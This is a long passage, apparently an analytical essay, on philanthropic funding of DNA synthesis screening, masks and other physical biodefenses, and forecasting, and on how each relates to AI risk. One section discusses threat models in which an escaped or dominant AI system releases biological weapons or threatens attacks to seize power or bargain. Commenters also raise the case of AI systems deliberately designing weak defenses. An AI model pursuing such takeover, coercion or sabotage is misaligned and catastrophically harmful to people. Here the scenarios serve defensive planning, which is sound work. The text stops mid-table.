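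The rule for researchers began on April 26, 2025. Nine days later, President Trump signed an order on the safety of biological research that told agencies to revise or replace it. The order also asked for legislative proposals to cover work without federal funding, according to ARI's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025). In July 2025, the administration included screening in its AI Action Plan. But the replacement policy took until November 5, 2026, 15 months after its deadline.

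AI helped bring in new supporters. In June 2026, researchers, technologists and former officials called for mandatory screening in an open letter, reprinted in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). The signatories included Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and David Baker, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry for designing proteins. Support also grew for other reasons. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) attributes the political momentum to national security concerns in both parties, biosecurity incidents and companies that wanted the same rules for everyone.

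### What is binding at the end of 2026

The new American policy is much stricter than the 2024 framework. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes its main requirements. Researchers with federal life sciences funding must buy DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA), verify their customers and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening systems. Researchers who break the rules can immediately lose their funding and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years.

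The screening requirements depend on federal funding, so a company that sells only to private customers can still ignore them. Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could extend screening to private buyers, but neither had become law by mid-November 2026. NTI wants Congress to combine them and pass the result early in its next term.

| | Status | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|
| US guidance of 2010, revised in 2023 | Voluntary | Nobody |
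| Industry consortium's protocol | Voluntary | Companies that choose to join |
| US policy of November 2026 | Binding in stages, fully from October 2027 | Federally funded researchers and the suppliers that want their business |
| US bills | Not law | Nobody yet |
| EU Biotech Act | Proposed, as of June 2026 | Nobody yet |
| British plans for mandatory screening | Government priority, as of June 2026 | Nobody yet |

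The economic argument for the British plans is that every £1 spent on mandatory screening would bring an estimated £3.50 in benefits by preventing pandemics, according to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe. Any such figure depends heavily on how likely one thinks a man-made pandemic is.

American rules have some effect abroad even without foreign laws. Sentinel Bio's staff spoke to a German supplier that had adopted better screening software because its customers wanted to qualify for US research grants.

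*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting in *Science*, reports that the bioengineer Drew Endy called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that benchtop machines already in use are exempt. A future president could also change the policy, since it isn't a law.

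### Was it complementarity?

Screening and the safeguards on AI models both help to prevent AI-assisted attacks, but by the definition given earlier they may be what economists call *substitutes*, meaning that each does less good when the other is in place. Suppose that 100 people try to make a biological weapon with the help of AI. Safeguards on the models would stop half of them, and screening would stop half of those who got that far. Either measure alone would stop 50 people, and both together would stop 75. Having both is therefore better than having one, but the sum is 75 − 50 − 50 + 0 = −25, and the negative result means that the two measures are substitutes in this example.

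Screening is therefore most valuable to someone who expects AI safeguards to fail. A funder with that worry has a good reason to pay for screening, whether or not its AI and screening programs make each other work better.

The two could still become complements if one made the other more effective. Sentinel Bio is supporting a system that would let researchers prove their legitimacy once and use the same credential with AI platforms and DNA suppliers. Sharing a credential might help both spot suspicious behavior that neither would notice alone. The system does not exist at scale yet, and it can't explain the benefits of grants made in 2017.

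Expertise is a more likely source of complementarity. When the White House wanted a safeguard against AI-enabled bioweapons, specialists had already worked out how to screen DNA orders. Their work probably helped the officials who wrote the rules, and Sentinel Bio says Alexanian advised on several major policies. But the government had published its own guidance in 2010, before any of these grants, so it did not need philanthropists to discover the idea. The grants probably helped more by supporting free software, technical standards and people who could advise on the details.

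Much of the help also went from AI to biosecurity, because worries about AI gave officials a new reason to require DNA synthesis screening, which biosecurity experts had wanted for years. If an AI funder's work had helped to create those worries, that could count as complementarity in the broad sense, but it would not show that biosecurity expertise improved AI grants.

### Was it an option paying off?

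Option value requires someone to learn something and make a different choice because of it. Suppose a funder in 2017 expects a screening grant to do 10 units of good, and AI later raises this to 25. If the funder would have made the grant anyway and does nothing differently afterwards, the extra 15 units come from the grant itself, and the option value is zero. A funder that saw a 20% chance of this increase in 2017 should have valued the grant at 10 + 0.2 × 15 = 13 units.

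Now suppose the funder has kept a biosecurity team. The team sees what AI has changed and makes further grants that do 6 units more good than the money would have done elsewhere. If the funder couldn't have made those grants without the team, the 6 units are the payoff from an option.

The 2023 grant to NTI might be an example, since it came after ChatGPT and specifically mentioned gene synthesis. However, its stated purpose was to reduce biological risks, and NTI had been developing IBBIS since about 2019. Open Philanthropy may have been continuing to support work that was going well. The 2017 grant did give NTI a little flexibility by including $750,000 for ideas it might have later.

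Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, offers a clearer case. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) write that new techniques and more capable AI have already forced it to change its plans. It is starting work on other places where an attacker might get help, such as contract laboratories, and says it would give screening a lower priority if screening stopped working well enough. It can make these changes because it has a team that follows the subject. But it is adjusting its own biosecurity work, so this is an argument for specialist staff in general and not for keeping them inside an AI funder.

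### Or just a good grant?

These were good biosecurity grants that became more valuable once AI-assisted attacks became a concern. Open Philanthropy thought they were worth making without AI, and AI policy benefited without anyone redirecting them. Even if the funder had closed its AI program in 2018, screening would still protect people from AI-assisted attacks today.

The extra value was only partly luck, though. NTI was worried that dangerous organisms were getting easier to make, and AI turned out to be one of the causes. Controlling access to a necessary material works against many versions of that threat, including ones nobody has thought of. A funder could reasonably expect grants like this to gain value from surprises more often than, say, grants for malaria nets, and count that in their favor when comparing the two.

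Hindsight makes such benefits look more common than they are. Screening stands out because AI made it more important, while NTI's planned work on disease surveillance and in China is less obviously connected to AI. A fair estimate would average all of the biosecurity program's grants, including those that AI made no more useful or made obsolete.

The case does support starting early. Founders Pledge could help launch IBBIS with $3 million in 2024 because NTI had spent about five years preparing it. An AI funder that became interested in screening only after ChatGPT could also have helped fund the launch, but it would have been too late to fund those five years of preparation. Someone had to fund that work when biosecurity was the only reason to do it, and a funder with a biosecurity program was much more likely to do so.

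## Masks, clean air and the risk from AI itself

DNA screening can prevent an attack. Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team also pays for protection in case one happens, including masks and air filters. An AI grantmaker's knowledge is almost no help in judging a mask. But the team's head, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, argues that masks could lower the risk from AI, because they would make biological weapons less useful to a hostile AI system.

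### The 2026 call for proposals

In April 2026 the team invited proposals for biosecurity projects, expecting to direct more than $100 million that year. Bakerlee (2026), in *Coefficient Giving is seeking proposals for biosecurity projects*, wrote that the problems were becoming more urgent and that the team wanted to spend more, and faster. Applicants had until May 11 to describe their idea in 500 words or fewer.

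Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* (2026) has four categories and 28 examples of projects the team might fund. Eight of the examples involve AI, and seven of those are in one category:

| Category | Typical projects | Examples involving AI | Knowledge of AI needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safeguards and governance | Testing AI models, trying to get around their safeguards, detecting misuse | 7 of 7 | A lot |
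| Policy and advocacy | Persuading governments to stockpile respirators or regulate DNA synthesis | 1 of 10 | Some |
| Field-building | Fellowships, training, help for founders | 0 of 5 | Little |
| Transmission suppression | Respirators, air filters, disinfectant vapors | 0 of 6 | Almost none |

One of the proposed safeguards projects would measure how quickly open-weight models, which anyone can download, are catching up on abilities relevant to bioweapons, and how much of this comes from distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. To judge this proposal, a funder needs someone who knows how companies train models and someone who knows which biological abilities are dangerous. If the AI and biosecurity teams have complementary expertise, grants like this one are where it would most likely show.

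For the transmission projects, by contrast, the team suggested testing whether household textiles could replace the filters in a homemade air cleaner, and designing a cheap device to count the particles inside a respirator. An engineer could help with either, but an AI specialist would have little to add.

These counts don't show where the money goes, because the team didn't set a budget for each category. Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours in August 2025 that most of the program's budget went to prevention, which includes AI safeguards and DNA screening. He added that protective measures might absorb much more money later.

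The team also listed work outside its core priorities, which it was much less likely to fund: intelligence gathering, detecting new pathogens by genetic sequencing, rapid diagnostics, germicidal ultraviolet light, protecting the food supply, and drugs or vaccines that could work against many pathogens. The list is slightly surprising, because detection and medical treatments make up half of the team's published strategy.

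### The Four Pillars

Snyder-Beattie set out that strategy in *The four pillars* (2025). He argues that listing dangerous pathogens and preparing a treatment for each cannot work against a determined enemy, who can choose one that isn't on the list. But every pathogen has to get into the body to harm it. There are only a few ways in, and the lungs are the hardest to protect. A good physical barrier should therefore work even against pathogens nobody has thought of.

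| Pillar | Goal | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Protective equipment | Most of the world's critical workers can get a good respirator within 24 hours | Under $500 million for 30 million respirators in the US |
| Protected buildings ("biohardening") | Ordinary people can convert a building within two weeks, cutting pathogens at least 1,000-fold | $5–10 million a year |
| Detection | Health authorities recognize any new pathogen at least a month before most people catch it | Under about $100 million a year |
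| Medical countermeasures | Researchers develop drugs and vaccines once they know what the threat is | None given |

Snyder-Beattie thinks the first three pillars might be feasible by the end of 2027 for less than $1 billion. They would allow more time for the fourth by keeping power plants, water systems and laboratories running.

The respirators he has in mind are elastomeric, with a reusable rubbery facepiece. A typical one filters out 99% of particles. If it also filters exhaled air, two people wearing them reduce the particles that pass between them by a factor of 100 × 100 = 10,000. He thinks that might be enough to block even the most contagious disease.

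They cost roughly $20 to $80 each. His estimate of thirty million for $500 million works out at under $17 each, so it depends on lower prices. He told 80,000 Hours that he was reasonably confident of reaching $10.

The other pillars are less developed. Disinfectant vapors can cut airborne pathogens about 10,000-fold in still air, but Snyder-Beattie expects only about a 30-fold cut in a real building, where air moves in and out. The improvised filters he suggests adding have so far worked only in theory. He expected that by the end of 2025, a detection project the program funds would be able to spot a new pathogen once 1% of a population had caught it, but his goal is 0.1%. If infections double every three days, as he assumes, detection at 1% gives about 20 days' warning, compared with 30 at 0.1%.

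The plan also assumes that people wear the masks properly, that they have clean places to eat and sleep, and that somebody stops the attacker after the first release. The last assumption seems the most doubtful if the attacker is an AI system with copies on many computers, as Snyder-Beattie acknowledges.

*How I think about catastrophic biological risk* explains why treatments have a lower priority. Masks and protected buildings have to be ready in advance, while treatments can wait until a crisis, when the world will know what it is facing and will spend far more. This doesn't explain the low priority of detection, since a warning system also has to exist before the outbreak. The team still invited proposals to persuade governments to pay for one.

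### Why an AI system might use a biological weapon

The team wanted to reduce the risk of "terrorists, states, or AI agents" acquiring powerful biological weapons. This counts AI agents among the possible attackers, whereas much of the concern about AI and biology is that a model might help a human attacker.

Snyder-Beattie gave 80,000 Hours the example of an AI system that has escaped from the company that made it but is not vastly more intelligent than people, while other companies are about to build stronger systems. Its prospects get worse every month, so it might take a desperate gamble. It would find a way to keep itself running without most of humanity, then release biological weapons, which can't infect computers, to stop its rivals from being built. It might also gain a lot just by threatening an attack.

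If people have good masks, the attack is less likely to succeed and the threat is less frightening. Snyder-Beattie calls this "deterrence by denial". Masks would also help people fight back, because those defending networks or shutting down data centers could keep going to work.

The connection with AI is a large part of his case for biosecurity. He has come to think that biological weapons are unlikely to kill everyone directly, and that most of the existential risk from biology is probably indirect. The indirect routes he finds hardest to rule out involve AI systems using such weapons to seize power or to bargain.

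In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, applied a similar argument to a much more powerful AI. In one ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, an AI system that already dominates the world kills almost everyone in 2030 with pathogens that spread unnoticed. Buterin estimated that cleaner air could cut the spread of an airborne disease fourfold, immediate diagnosis and isolation threefold, and stronger immune defenses 1.5-fold, for a combined 18-fold reduction.

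Buterin gives a range of 10- to 20-fold for the cut in transmission and says this would stop even measles. In a population without immunity, a person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others, so an 18-fold cut would stop it but a tenfold cut might not. Buterin does not think defenses have to be perfect, because an AI system in a strong position has a lot to lose and a high chance of even partial failure might deter it from attacking.

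This suggests that deterrence works better on Buterin's AI than on Snyder-Beattie's. If a dominant AI system has a 90% chance of getting what it wants by waiting, it should attack only if the attack is more than 90% likely to work, and even mediocre defenses could keep the odds below that. An escaped system that expects its rivals to replace it might have a 5% chance if it waits, so it would gain by attacking with a 10% chance of success. Masks probably wouldn't deter that system, though they could save a great many people when it attacked.

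### What masks cannot do

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Snyder-Beattie, raised a common objection to preparing for biological attacks when very powerful AI may come soon. The objection is that if the AI is on our side, it will design better protection than we can, and if it is hostile, it will overwhelm whatever protection we have.

Snyder-Beattie replied that even a brilliant AI system on our side would need time to manufacture masks and filters, while a less capable hostile one might design many weapons quickly. *Biosecurity Strategy* (Scharfman and Strahle, 2026) also argues that AI speeds up attacks more than it speeds up the building of physical defenses. Snyder-Beattie thinks there could be many hostile AI systems that are dangerous but not unstoppable. People have already tried to make destructive ones on purpose. Soon after GPT-4 came out, somebody used it to build ChaosGPT, a program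 whose goal was to destroy humanity, but it was too incompetent to do any harm.

A harder objection is that a capable AI system would have other ways to attack. Snyder-Beattie lists cyberattacks and drones among the main weaknesses of his plan. The researcher Abram Demski argued, in the discussion under Kokotajlo (2025), *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, that a superintelligent system would probably find a better method than any people can think of.

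The value of masks depends on how good the attacker's next best plan is. Suppose an AI system's biological attack would succeed 50% of the time and its next best plan 40% of the time. If masks made the biological attack impossible, the system would switch plans, and its chance of success would fall by only 10 percentage points. If the next best plan would work only 5% of the time, the same masks would cut the system's chance of success by 45 points. A more capable system probably has more good plans to choose from, so masks should help most against AI systems of moderate ability and against people who use AI.

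Demski also pointed out that in the *AI 2027* scenario, the AI systems themselves would design the defenses and could make bad ones on purpose. Tom Davidson, another commenter, thought people could catch this by asking human experts for their own list of the best defensive projects and checking what the AI had left out. Kokotajlo doubted people would agree on what the omissions meant, but accepted that the situation would be different if everyone at the AI company distrusted its system and cared about defense.

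The worry about sabotage applies more to Buterin's plan, which relies on technology that AI hasn't invented yet, than to respirators. Ordinary factories can make respirators today, and people can test them with a particle counter. A respirator in a closet can't be hacked, although whoever controls the news could still persuade people not to wear it.

Masks also do nothing to make AI trustworthy. Kokotajlo's main disagreement with Buterin was that the most powerful AI systems have to be trustworthy, whatever protection people have against weaker ones. Buterin agrees that work on making AI safe is still good, but he argues that protection would make a hostile leading system less disastrous, particularly when other systems are not far behind. Davidson further concluded that if defense works, people should be much less worried about a world in which only one company has learned to make its AI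 trustworthy.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, doubted that such defenses would arrive in time. He asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared. His example is a reason to be pessimistic about relying on markets and governments, but also a reason for philanthropists to pay for masks early.

These arguments justify some spending on masks as protection against AI, though much less than they would if biological weapons were an AI system's only option. They don't justify spending less on making AI safe. The masks would also protect people from natural pandemics and from biological attacks by terrorists or states, which may be reason enough to buy them.

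### When two defenses overlap

Physical defenses can overlap with AI safeguards, as DNA screening does. Snyder-Beattie estimates a 1% to 3% chance that a biological catastrophe will threaten human survival within our lifetimes. If safeguards and physical defenses each halve a 1% risk, either alone removes 0.5 percentage points, but together they remove only 0.75, so the formula for complements gives −0.25.

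The overlap could be larger or smaller. If both measures stopped only the same clumsy attackers, together they would remove only 0.5 points. If human and AI attackers each accounted for half the risk, and safeguards stopped the humans while physical defenses stopped the AIs, the two measures would remove the full 1 point.

Having both still makes sense. *Defense in depth*, a short reference article, explains that when risks multiply in this way, halving any layer's chance of failure halves the total risk, however strong the other layers are. Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) also favored several layers, from AI safeguards and DNA screening to preparations for when prevention fails.

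The two teams' knowledge can be complementary even though their results overlap. Suppose a biologist explains to the AI team which questions a misuse detector has to catch, and as a result AI safeguards stop another 5% of the original risk. The table shows how many percentage points the programs would remove if each measure is strong, and if each is weak:

| | Safeguards alone | Physical defenses alone | Both, without sharing expertise | Both, sharing expertise | Result of the formula |
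|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each halves the risk | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.775 | −0.225 |
| Each cuts it by a tenth | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.235 | +0.035 |

When both measures are strong, the biologist's advice helps, but its benefit is much smaller than the loss from overlap. If each measure alone removes at least half of the risk, no amount of shared expertise can make the programs complements, because together they cannot remove more than all of it. When both are weak, they hardly overlap, and a little shared expertise is enough to make the programs complements. Nobody knows the true figures, but few people own a good respirator, so physical defenses are probably still weak. The two programs may therefore be complements now and become substitutes if they succeed.

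Deterrence could also reverse the result. Suppose an attack would certainly succeed against an unprotected world, each measure alone would cut its chance of success to 60%, and the attacker will give up if the chance falls below 40%. Neither measure alone deters the attacker. Together they cut the chance to 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%, so the attacker gives up and the whole 1-point risk disappears. The formula gives 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 + 0 = +0.2.

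Timing might matter even more, because a stockpile can't help against an attack that comes before it exists. If AI safeguards hold off the first serious attack for two years while factories make masks, the safeguards make the masks more valuable.

The Four Pillars include an example of this kind of dependence. Snyder-Beattie's worst case is mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms made of mirror-image molecules that immune systems might fail to recognize. They could persist in soil and dust, so people would need protected buildings. But he notes that these would not help much without masks, because somebody would still have to go out for food and keep the power on.

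### Who needs to work together

An AI funder that accepts the argument for masks doesn't need a biosecurity team to act on it. It could fund ProEquip, which works on stockpiling respirators for critical workers, or Blueprint Biosecurity, which develops masks and air disinfection. Coefficient Giving already supports both. The masks would lower AI risk by the same amount whichever fund paid for them.

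The project mostly needs people who understand manufacturing and logistics. One person working on it in 2025 had a degree in mechanical engineering and had briefly run METR, the AI evaluation group. Good managers can change causes, as she did, but her move isn't evidence that working on masks requires knowledge of AI. Half of Snyder-Beattie's team had no background in biology.

Knowledge of AI has probably influenced the plan's schedule. When asked whether AI progress explained his deadline of about two and a half years, Snyder-Beattie said "possibly". He added that even a 10% chance of AI speeding up the creation of biological weapons would justify a sprint. If AI progress did influence the deadline, then AI expertise helped the biosecurity program, but there is no sign that knowledge of masks has changed an AI grant.

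He does offer some evidence for having specialists on staff. He thinks his team's research is better because it feeds directly into funding decisions, and he first heard about disinfectant vapors from a Johns Hopkins professor at a happy hour in Washington. A funder that bought advice only when it had a question might never have heard about the vapors. But the tip helped the biosecurity program. The AI program would benefit in the same way only if the biosecurity staff heard something about AI models or their misuse and passed it on.

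## Coefficient Giving's Forecasting Fund, closed in 2026

In 2026, Coefficient Giving expanded its biosecurity program but closed its forecasting program. Forecasters estimate the probability of future events and later check their accuracy. AI grantmakers can use these forecasts because much of their work depends on how fast AI will improve and how dangerous it will become. Coefficient Giving's AI governance team made forecasting grants before forecasting had its own program, and the AI fund now makes some of them.

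### A program of its own

According to Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting*, the funder had supported forecasting projects since 2015. Recipients included the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who showed that choosing good forecasters, training them and combining their estimates improves accuracy, and Metaculus, a website where people make and compare predictions. In August 2023 the funder hired Benjamin Tereick to lead this work, and Javier Prieto later joined him full-time from the AI governance team. Tereick announced the forecasting program in *New Grantmaking Program* in February 2024.

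The funder argued that politicians, officials and scientists often base decisions that affect millions of people on vague judgments. If nobody states a probability in advance, it is hard to tell after a war or a pandemic whether the responsible institution should have foreseen it, or whom to trust next time. Tereick wanted to persuade decision-makers to use forecasts, and to supply forecasts that could change their decisions. He was still uncertain which kinds of project were most promising.

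The two-person team also ran the funder's internal forecasting. Grantmakers there often predict a grant's results when they approve it, and Prieto reported on the accuracy of these predictions in 2022. This work could improve grants in every program, including AI. But Tereick expected the internal work to be less public, and AI grants that it changed are hard to find.

Coefficient Giving says the fund supported forecasting platforms and tools, research on forecasting methods, tournaments on questions relevant to the funder's other programs, and projects to get forecasts used in important decisions. An early count found 22 grants worth over $26 million, and the fund eventually made more than 30 grants worth over $50 million. It gave away $15.9 million in 2025, according to a commenter in the dispute described below. That was about 5% of what Coefficient Giving spent on AI that year, and a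 quarter of what it spent on biosecurity.

### The closure

The fund's last large project was a call for proposals on AI tools, with a planned budget of $8 million to $10 million. Coefficient Giving wanted AI systems that could answer forecasting questions, build models for human forecasters, or break vague questions into measurable parts. It also wanted tools for sound reasoning, such as fact-checkers, and tests of whether AI models' confidence matches their accuracy.

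Applications closed on February 6, 2026. On February 25 Coefficient Giving announced that it was winding down the fund and would probably support fewer proposals than planned. The fund became inactive on March 30, though Coefficient Giving says it still makes "key forecasting grants" through other funds, such as its AI fund.

Coefficient Giving has given no public reason for the closure. Nuño Sempere, who writes a newsletter about forecasting, covered it in a section that only paying subscribers can read. One guess is that the funder wanted the money for its AI grants, which it was expanding very quickly, because its rule is to move money to wherever an extra dollar does the most good. Another is that it expected human forecasts to become less valuable, since its own forecasting team thought AI would soon match or beat the best superforecasters. The decision looks fairly sudden, because a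 funder that planned to close a program would be unlikely to invite $10 million of new proposals first.

Forecasters can still get money from AI funders. In mid-March, a Coefficient Giving call for courses, fellowships and events still included forecasting, according to *Coefficient Giving* (2026), a notice from CSDE, a University of Washington research center. EA Funds also names forecasting as a supporting field for its new AI fund.

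### The case for stopping altogether

After the fund closed, Marcus Abramovitch argued in *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* (2026) that donors should go further and stop funding forecasting. Abramovitch is a skilled forecaster who was the top-ranked user of Manifold, a prediction market, for about a year and has won tens of thousands of dollars on real-money markets.

Abramovitch estimated that donors connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its resources, had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting. Coefficient Giving's fund accounts for about half of this rough figure. Abramovitch also said that the Swift Centre, a forecasting group, had received millions. The group replied that it had not and that it earned most of its money from clients, and he accepted the correction. Another commenter estimated that donors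 focused on AI and the long-term future spent perhaps $10 million a year on forecasting, and only if projects such as METR and *AI 2027* are counted.

Abramovitch accepted that forecasting may have been worth trying, but argued that a funder that makes risky bets in the hope of a few big successes should stop if the successes don't come. He wrote that campaigners have gotten hundreds of millions of hens out of cages and that the Against Malaria Foundation has saved about 200,000 lives. He knew of no comparable case in which a forecast led to a demonstrably better decision.

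By that standard, a funder would also have to close much of its AI safety work, because nobody can count the catastrophes it has prevented. Abramovitch is more lenient toward AI policy, where he counts laws that "have passed or almost passed" as results. A forecast that changed an important decision should count too.

Abramovitch's argument about where the money went is more convincing. If decision-makers valued forecasts, he would expect donors to pay mostly for answers to important questions, but they have paid mostly for platforms and tools. The commercial prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket have raised billions of dollars without philanthropy, and much of their business is betting on sports and short-term price changes. He suspects that his community funds forecasting largely because its members enjoy it.

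Several people who work in forecasting partly agreed. The Swift Centre's representative thought that platforms and research had received too much funding, and that work to help institutions use forecasts had received almost none. A superforecaster at Founders Pledge doubted that any important institution would respond differently to a 63% forecast than to a 65% one. On this view, the main benefit of forecasting is the discipline of writing clear questions, recording disagreements and revising estimates.

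An AI funder needs to avoid large forecasting errors more than it needs precise forecasts. Suppose a safeguard costs 10 units and would prevent a loss of 100 if AI gained some dangerous ability this year. The safeguard is worth buying if the chance of that happening is above 10%. Correcting a forecast from 5% to 15% would change the decision, but correcting one from 63% to 65% would not.

Abramovitch thought that asking three smart people would produce more useful information than asking a crowd of forecasters. A researcher who studies forecasts in economics replied that asking three people is itself forecasting, and that research shows how to do it better. In the researcher's own data, averaging people's answers reduced the mean squared error by about 60%, and further adjustments removed about 60% of what was left, leaving about 16% of the original error. Much of the benefit of averaging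 came from the first five or ten people.

The same researcher uses forecasts to decide how large an experiment needs to be. The novice biology trial shows how this could help AI research. Its designers expected more than twice as many people to succeed as the superforecasters predicted, so they recruited too few people to detect a modest benefit reliably. If they had seen the superforecasters' predictions first, they would have had good reason to enlarge the trial or choose easier tasks.

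### What the forecasters say they have changed

Josh Rosenberg, the chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, replied under the essay and declared his interest. Abramovitch says the institute has received tens of millions of dollars. Rosenberg shared many of the concerns and wrote that the field's impact was "far from the dream I've long had for it." But he thought forecasting had influenced important decisions, mostly in private.

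He said that the institute had informed AI companies' policies on when more capable models need more safeguards, advised senior US national security officials, and contributed to research at American and British agencies. He could not share many details, so outsiders cannot check how much difference this made. Some public work fits his account, including the institute's studies of biological risk and a pilot survey it ran with METR. *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (METR, 2025) describes the survey, in which eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters were asked how much AI progress might speed up if AI could do AI research, and how this might affect society. Both examples show that people working on AI risk want forecasts, but not that the forecasts changed what anyone did.

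Payment is indirect evidence that forecasts are useful, since companies rarely keep paying for advice they find useless. One commenter had the impression that AI companies pay the institute for forecasts they use in safety planning, and the Swift Centre says it has also advised leading AI companies. But if companies will pay for forecasts, philanthropists don't need to, except to keep the forecasters independent or to make the results public.

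Rosenberg also pointed out that the International AI Safety Report, the AI Index and several newspapers cite the institute's work. These citations show that its forecasts reach important readers, but they are weak evidence of influence, because writers often cite a survey for a number to support a point they already planned to make.

His best example is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts predicted long-term dangers from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The organizers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accuracy. The forecasts implied that AI would soon reach the top of most existing benchmarks. They also showed that progress on those benchmarks had little to do with why people disagreed about AI's effects on the world. Rosenberg says he was told that these findings helped prompt Open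 Philanthropy's call for better AI benchmarks, and that the call cites the tournament.

If so, forecasting research changed what an AI funder asked researchers to build, which is what complementarity requires. Anyone who followed the scores could see that the tests were getting too easy. It was much less obvious that the tests were failing to settle the main disagreements about AI, and asking people on both sides for forecasts is a good way to find that out. But the AI governance team still handled forecasting grants when the tournament took place, so this benefit did not depend on a separate forecasting program.

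The institute has also done commissioned research for Coefficient Giving's grantmakers. A funder can buy such research without having its own forecasting team.

Rosenberg thinks it is fairer to compare the institute with think tanks and research groups such as Epoch AI, whose benefits are also spread thinly over many readers. That is reasonable, but forecasters could do more to measure their influence. They could ask clients what they plan to do before showing them a forecast, and later check whether they did something else. The economics researcher is planning a randomized trial of how forecasts affect decisions, which would be better evidence than anything either side produced in the dispute.

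### A poor record on AI progress

Influence is only good if the forecasts are reasonably accurate. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and subject experts had been about equally accurate overall. The experts did better on AI, although neither group did well. According to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the AI progress that occurred, and experts 24.6%.

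The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly asks AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in the industry and superforecasters the same kinds of questions over three years. Karger, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, report that the median expert saw a 60% chance of AI solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of these famous mathematics problems in September 2026. This fits the experts' forecast, since they thought it would probably happen by 2040. A more recent forecast looks worse, because in the summer of 2026 top forecasters, human and AI, saw only a 5% chance of it happening that year, according to Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*.

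One surprise of that size proves little, but there have been many. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with results, including his own as a member of the panel:

| | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | 32% (Todd, who expected more than most) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
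| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, by METR's measure | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most, AI experts underestimated it somewhat less, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Forecasters did better on the wider economy, where most correctly expected no large effects on growth or employment by now. But they overestimated how much AI would help beginners in the laboratory. Forecasters seem to have underestimated AI's performance on tests more than its effects when people use it.

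Because of these errors, a funder that relied on superforecasters would have prepared for slower progress than occurred. In the earlier example, a 5% forecast would have persuaded the funder not to buy the safeguard. The forecasting program can therefore harm AI work if bad forecasts lead to worse AI grants.

Still, Todd could make this comparison only because people had written their forecasts down. Rosenberg also finds the accuracy of experts and superforecasters on AI disappointing, but hopes to use the panel to identify the people who forecast AI best. The panelists are also learning. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in a survey from April and May 2026, both groups expected more impact from AI than they had about nine months earlier.

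The panel has also had trouble with its questions. One asked people to predict other people's judgments, and the Forecasting Research Institute had to reword its report after a critic showed that it had misinterpreted the answers, as readers noted in the comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

Another forecast, the scenario *AI 2027* by Kokotajlo and others, has done much better. One of the Swift Centre's forecasters told Abramovitch that it should count as a success for the field. Todd reports that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario, which makes it one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. It was a detailed account by a few people who had thought hard about AI, rather than the average of a large panel. This suggests that forecasting skill is most useful to an AI funder when combined with knowledge of AI.

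### AI forecasters catch up

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs ForecastBench, which asks AI systems about events that have not happened yet, so the systems can't have learned the answers in training. Some questions come from prediction markets and similar websites, and a computer generates the rest from data such as share prices and records of armed conflict.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the median superforecaster on the market questions. A simple extrapolation the previous October had projected parity slightly later, in November 2026.

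The comparison is weaker than it sounds because superforecasters last took part in 2024. The institute estimates how they would have done on newer questions, and planned a new round with them for the fall of 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters had worked mostly alone and seldom updated their forecasts, although teams that discuss and update do better. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but its objection seems fair.

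The market questions are also a problem because participants can see the market's current price, which is already a good forecast. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that by August 11, none of ForecastBench's 527 forecasters had clearly beaten that price, and neither had the superforecasters' median. A system could do well by copying the market, so a good score is weak evidence of skill on questions that no market has priced, which make up most of an AI funder's questions.

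Metaculus avoids the outdated comparison by having professional forecasters and AI bots answer new questions each season. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's average score against the professionals. A score below zero means that the professionals did better:

| Season | Bots' score |
|---|---|
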